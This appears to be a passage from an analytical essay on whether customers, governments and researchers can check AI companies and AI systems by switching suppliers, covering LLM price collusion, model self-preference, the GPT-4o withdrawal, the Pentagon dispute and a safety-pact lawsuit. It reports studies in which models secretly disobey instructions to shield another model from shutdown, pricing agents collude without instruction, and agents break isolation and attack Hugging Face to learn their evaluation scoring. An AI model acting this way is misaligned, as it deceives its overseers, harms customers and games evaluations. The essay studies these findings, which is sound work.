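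Customers in this market could switch firms in any round, but switching helped them little because both firms charged too much. There had been no meeting, treaty or promise to verify, so this kind of collusion does not need the abilities Yudkowsky describes.

Fish and colleagues report that the main results also held when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent, which matters because two copies of GPT-4 are hardly independent rivals. The results also held when demand was uneven or noisy, and with the much more capable GPT-5.2. Agents in a simulated auction behaved similarly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents divided the market between them when firms sold several goods and decided how much of each to supply. This can be worse for customers than high prices alone, because a customer who wants to leave one seller may find that the other has stopped competing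 for that product.

These agents were doing what their firms wanted, and human managers also avoid price wars. The experiments show that AIs can stop competing on price without being told to, but not that they would side with one another against the people they work for. The main experiment also had only two firms, and a pact is generally harder to keep among more firms.

How readily AIs cooperate also depends heavily on the model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in several standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. People cooperate in roughly 20–50% of cases. Every model fell outside that range, either cooperating far more often or never cooperating. In a game that tested whether models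 could settle on a shared convention, ten of the twelve did. A market of highly cooperative models might easily slide into collusion, but a single model that never cooperates could disrupt it.

### Whether models favour other models

AIs might also treat people badly without any bargain, if they preferred one another. Laurito and colleagues tested a mild form of this preference in an experiment published in 2025. They showed five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked which item they would choose. When the items were products and the model was GPT-4, human judges chose the item it had described 36% of the time, while the language models chose it 77–95% of the time.

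The five models had also written the machine descriptions, so *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) could test whether each model favoured its own work. For products, a model chose its own text over the human text 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' text over the human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from the same developer, showed no sign of favouring each other's text.

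This makes exit a weaker protection, at least for people whose work AIs judge. A job applicant who loses out to machine-written applications at one firm would probably face the same preference at another firm that used a different developer's model. But a shared preference for a style of prose isn't the same as loyalty to other AIs. The models saw only the text and may have liked its style regardless of who wrote it. They are also old models by now.

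Other experiments have found that models favour themselves. In one set of tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models chose the option aligned with themselves over one aligned with another party 65.6% of the time. Telling them to be neutral made little difference. If AIs also favoured themselves when dealing with one another, this might help keep them rivals.

Models also don't consistently rank machines above people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested whether eight models would delegate a task to a human expert or an algorithm. Their preferences were inconsistent and varied with how the task was presented.

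The computer scientist Dawn Song and her colleagues report a more worrying result in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They tested eight models from six developers on tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other model, in some tests up to 99% of the time, though nobody had asked them to protect it. They protected even a model they recognised as uncooperative, though less strongly than one that had worked well with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 often objected openly, while the other models tended to act in secret.

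The secrecy matters for Drexler's proposal, since a critic that shields the AI it should be criticising is useless. But the study doesn't show that models put other models ahead of people. Song told the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, that her team had not yet tested whether models would do the same to save a person's job. The team also did not know why the models protected each other. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data or overextending a rule against causing harm. A model that protected anyone under threat would be much better for people than one that protected only other AIs, but both would have behaved the same way in these tests.

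### Copies and rivals

AI agents have also acted together outside planned experiments on cooperation. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large number of OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. Many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how their evaluation was scored.

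The developer believed that these agents were separate, but they were not. This counts against any plan that relies on keeping AIs apart. The case also shows that even a large number of agents can act together if they have similar aims.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how rivals would behave. Copies of one model start with the same habits and much the same goals, and each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. They may have nothing to gain by competing. A thousand copies are more like the provinces of one empire than a thousand independent states, and a person who moves from one copy to another is still under the same power. AIs from different developers may have more reason to compete, since one company's gain is often another's loss. But the companies could agree to stop competing whatever their AIs did, and similar training can give separately built AIs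 similar goals.

A better test of the dispute would use AIs from several developers, give them conflicting goals, and offer them a scheme that would benefit all of them at people's expense. Researchers could vary the number of AIs, how freely they communicate, and the reward for exposing the scheme. If Drexler is right, such schemes should collapse as the AIs become more numerous and varied. Yudkowsky could accept that result for today's systems and still expect the schemes to hold among AIs that can verify one another's promises, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as AIs became more capable.

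## Switching between AI suppliers today

Companies still own and run the leading AI systems, and their customers can leave. ChatGPT users left, or threatened to, in two large protests against its maker, OpenAI. Both times OpenAI made some concessions within days, but it is hard to tell whether it was responding to departures or complaints.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Some had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved, and others regarded it as a friend. A Reddit post calling the change a bait-and-switch drew 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the model back for paying customers. In a post quoted in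 Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about GPT-4o.

Some subscribers were leaving at the time, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which suggests that it was protecting its revenue, though it may just have been unwilling to run an old model for free.

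The public protest was almost entirely voice, meaning complaint rather than exit. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X tagged #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work, but few talked of moving to a rival. Lai explains this in Hirschman's terms. Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o ("Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote), so they could not take it to another company and could only complain.

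The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this to be about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. If all 100,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, which it could easily afford.

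Voice had some effect, since OpenAI credits the August complaints with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. This change probably pleased many people who had already moved on, but it did not give the protesters what they wanted.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent. Both studies probably understate exit, because people who were happy with another assistant had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

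### Leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon

The second protest began with a quarrel between the US military and Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that decide to strike without human oversight. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and stop firms that worked with the government from working with Anthropic.

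Anthropic refused, and on Friday 27 February the government applied the label. Within hours OpenAI had agreed to replace Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $200 million. The next day, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% above their usual rate and downloads fell by 13%, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday, and the most popular on all phones by Monday.

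Altman spent the weekend defending the deal. OpenAI argued that it had secured the same restrictions as Anthropic by another route (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). By Monday night Altman had called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised to amend it. Under the new terms, the military may not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies, and defence intelligence agencies need a separate agreement to use the systems at all (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

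So the company changed its conduct, at least on paper. But it kept the contract, and legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce the amendments, which did not cover autonomous weapons.

Exit may have helped bring this about, but it coincided with voice. While customers were deleting the app, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one of the company's researchers wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Nobody outside the company can say which of these worried Altman most.

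The figures also make the shift look bigger than it was. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users deleted the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to about four in a thousand. App-store charts measure new downloads, not how many people stay, and 9to5Mac reported that the backlash put Claude on top only "briefly".

The Pentagon gained most from being able to switch. When one supplier set conditions, the Pentagon found another the same day. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Nolan that AI companies could have "closed ranks" on behalf of the public, but had let the government play them off against one another. The same competition that helps a weak customer leave a bad supplier also lets a powerful customer avoid a supplier's ethical limits. Consumers who moved to Claude partly made up for this by rewarding the company that had refused, although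 Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

### What a user loses by moving

Many people already use more than one AI assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and 43% relied on different ones for different tasks. People who split their tasks this way can punish a company without cancelling anything, by giving more of their work to a competitor.

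Still, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. No matching survey exists from before the Pentagon protest, so these figures cannot show how many people permanently switched assistants because of it, but ChatGPT remained far ahead three months later.

A smaller survey from late 2025 suggests that switching is easier. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and they call switching costs negligible. But they recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four fifths of their respondents used AI every day, so their sample is less typical of AI users than Zou's.

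Ordinary users who switch assistants mostly stand to lose the information their old assistant has about them. Many assistants now keep notes on a user's job, family and tastes. A man interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it had information about his passion for birds, whereas "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo".

Rival companies have an interest in reducing this loss, much as the Elector of Brandenburg did when he offered the Huguenots houses and tax relief. On 2 March 2026, with protesters still arriving from ChatGPT, Anthropic made Claude's memory feature free and released a tool for importing memories. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026), the user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, which lists the information it has about her, and then gives the list to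 Claude. Later that month, Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced a similar tool for Gemini that can also import old chats. But the copy-and-paste method depends on the old assistant giving a full answer, and the company that owns it gains nothing by helping a customer leave.

The notes may also be less useful after the move. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) says that the big companies share no common format for memories, and cites a finding that AI agents perform worse when they simply share memories across different models. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) cites the same result and another test, in which memories built by one model led to only small differences when other models used them. The effect seems to depend largely on how the system stores memories.

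A list of facts may not be enough for people attached to an AI companion. Lai describes earlier research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users recreated their companion on another service, while those who thought of it as inseparable from the app grieved as if it had died. How hard it was to switch depended partly on what users believed the companion was. In February 2026, some GPT-4o users also tried to recreate theirs, building their own versions through the API, which lets outside programs use a model.

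People also have to know what a company is doing before they can leave over it, so a company has little to fear from customers who would object to a practice but don't know about it. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether the maker of their own assistant trained on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

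### Contracts and switching rules

Business customers get more notice than individuals. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities can keep using some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in the API when it removed the model from ChatGPT, but on 17 February 2026 it withdrew the API version that matched the GPT-4o people had used in ChatGPT. Wu points out that the newest version developers could still rely on dated from November 2024.

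A business can protect itself by using several suppliers at once, and Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders in which most organisations did so. Its employees have less choice. Employers or schools provide nearly three quarters of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, so the user usually cannot move the subscription to another supplier. In August 2025, one #keep4o protester was "stuck on a teams account" that had lost GPT-4o.

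European law gives both groups some help. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can get a machine-readable copy of the personal data she has given a company and pass it to a competitor. Regulators generally do not extend this right to what the company has inferred about her, so an assistant's conclusions about her character may stay with the company.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, goes further for cloud services, including AI services sold this way. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then help move the customer's data, normally within 30 days, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch. It may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

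These rules cover data, but much of what a business loses by switching is its experience with a particular model. Regulation can't make two models behave alike, so a firm that has spent a year learning which instructions make one model read invoices correctly has to test them all again on the next one.

### Models that nobody can take back

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all released such models. Once people have copies, the developer cannot retire the model as OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Wu found 976 posts in which users asked OpenAI for a lasting way to use GPT-4o, such as publishing its weights or letting people run it themselves. These made up only 3.5% of the posts with explicit demands,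 although no other remedy would have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing the model again later.

A downloaded model can protect people who never use it, much as a ruler who stayed out of the pact would have protected the printer. Suppliers cannot remove this option by agreeing among themselves, but it protects people less when the open model is much worse, and open models have usually trailed the best closed ones. Large models also need expensive hardware, which most people would have to rent. However, several hosting firms can offer the same model, so a customer can change firms and keep the model she is used to.

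A user can take refuge in an open model, but she can count on keeping only the version she downloads. If the developer stops publishing new versions, hers will slowly fall behind. The permanence of downloaded copies can also harm other people. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, which it could not have done to copies on other people's computers. If a published model turned out to help criminals plan attacks, nobody could take back their copies.

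### A pact against customers or a safety agreement

The exits described so far depend on suppliers competing. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to compete less. The case rests largely on the events of 12 September, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that day urging the industry to slow AI development together for the sake of safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly said they agreed with him. The subscribers, who hope to represent paying users across the country, argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

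A safety agreement between AI companies can look the same to a customer as a pact against her. If four companies agree to each hold back a better model for six months, that is joint suppression, whatever their motives. She keeps paying the same price for a worse model than competition would have given her, and none of the four will offer her a better one.

But if an AI system escapes its maker's control, it may also harm people who have never used it, and they cannot protect themselves by switching suppliers. Customers' freedom to leave may even increase the danger, because a company that slows down alone can lose them to a less careful rival. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. An agreement among rivals is an obvious way to relieve that pressure.

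The subscribers object to AI companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" would make a disaster more likely. He has a point, since companies that may lawfully meet to agree on delaying dangerous models could also use those meetings to keep cheaper models off the market for longer.

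Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. The route the subscribers recommend may also be blocked, because President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption.

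The suit will depend on whether the companies made an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public does not prove that they did. If they do make one, its terms would be better evidence of its purpose than their speeches. An agreement limited to specific dangers, published in full and checked by outsiders, would leave the companies free to compete on price, privacy and service. A secret promise to release nothing new before the spring would be much harder to defend.

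Iwry's complaint about the Pentagon raises the same difficulty. If the AI companies had jointly refused to work without Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could rightly have called that a pact against a customer. Many people would still have welcomed the pact because it would have protected those the Pentagon might watch or kill.

### Countries as customers

Governments may soon depend on foreign AI companies much as individuals do. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence first. It warns that this could leave the United States economically dominant and everyone else relying on its goodwill, including middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of the European Union.

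Forethought argues that middle powers should help the United States stay ahead of China, on condition that their companies and armed forces get access to the best AI. To make this condition believable, they need an outside option, so they should be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses. They have leverage because the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. As a last resort, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

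The plan also includes gentler measures. Middle powers could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in the AI companies, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive for the supplier. But a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American AI would suffer more from a cutoff than the supplier would.

The threat to turn to China is only as strong as China is good as an alternative. Taiwan could hardly use it, because China claims the island as its own territory. Japan and South Korea would also find it hard to use, because they rely on American troops for their defence. Even a country that could switch might find that China treated it no better, or that America and China had agreed on whom to exclude. The middle powers would also have to act together. If the Netherlands withheld its chipmaking machines while Japan made a private deal with Washington,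 Japan would get access to American AI and leave the Dutch with the losses.

Forethought worries that the bargain might last only until America no longer needs its allies. It suggests that the allies demand the means to disable American data centres, which would be dangerous for anyone to hold in a crisis. As a backup, it proposes that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help any country crush the others. This would bind the United States only if no American government could retrain or replace the system, and Forethought admits that handing over so much power permanently might seem insane. The essay also lists a familiar drawback, that a world of several strong powers is more likely to go to war.

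### How much the companies still need people

All these threats work only while the stronger side has something to lose, and AI companies still do. In Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT's users and 34% of Claude's had a paid plan, and about four fifths of ChatGPT's paying users paid for it themselves. At $20 a month, some 830,000 subscribers, less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's users, would bring in $200 million in a year, which was the Pentagon deal's maximum value. A fairly small boycott could therefore cost a company more than the contract that provoked it, provided that the people who left had been paying and stayed away.

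Researchers have more power individually, because a company cannot quickly replace them and its rivals want to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back in charge within five days of his dismissal, and hardly anyone had to leave.

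This was an almost pure case of the threat of exit, but it did not clearly protect anyone weak. The board existed partly to restrain the company on the public's behalf, and the employees overruled it by threatening to leave. In March 2026 OpenAI's staff used their voice for a more public-spirited cause and got an amended contract.

How long researchers keep this power depends on how much of their work AI takes over. The statement that employees of several AI companies signed in July 2026 also called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They gave safety as the reason, but they also had a personal stake, because a company whose AI can do its research has much less to fear from researchers resigning.
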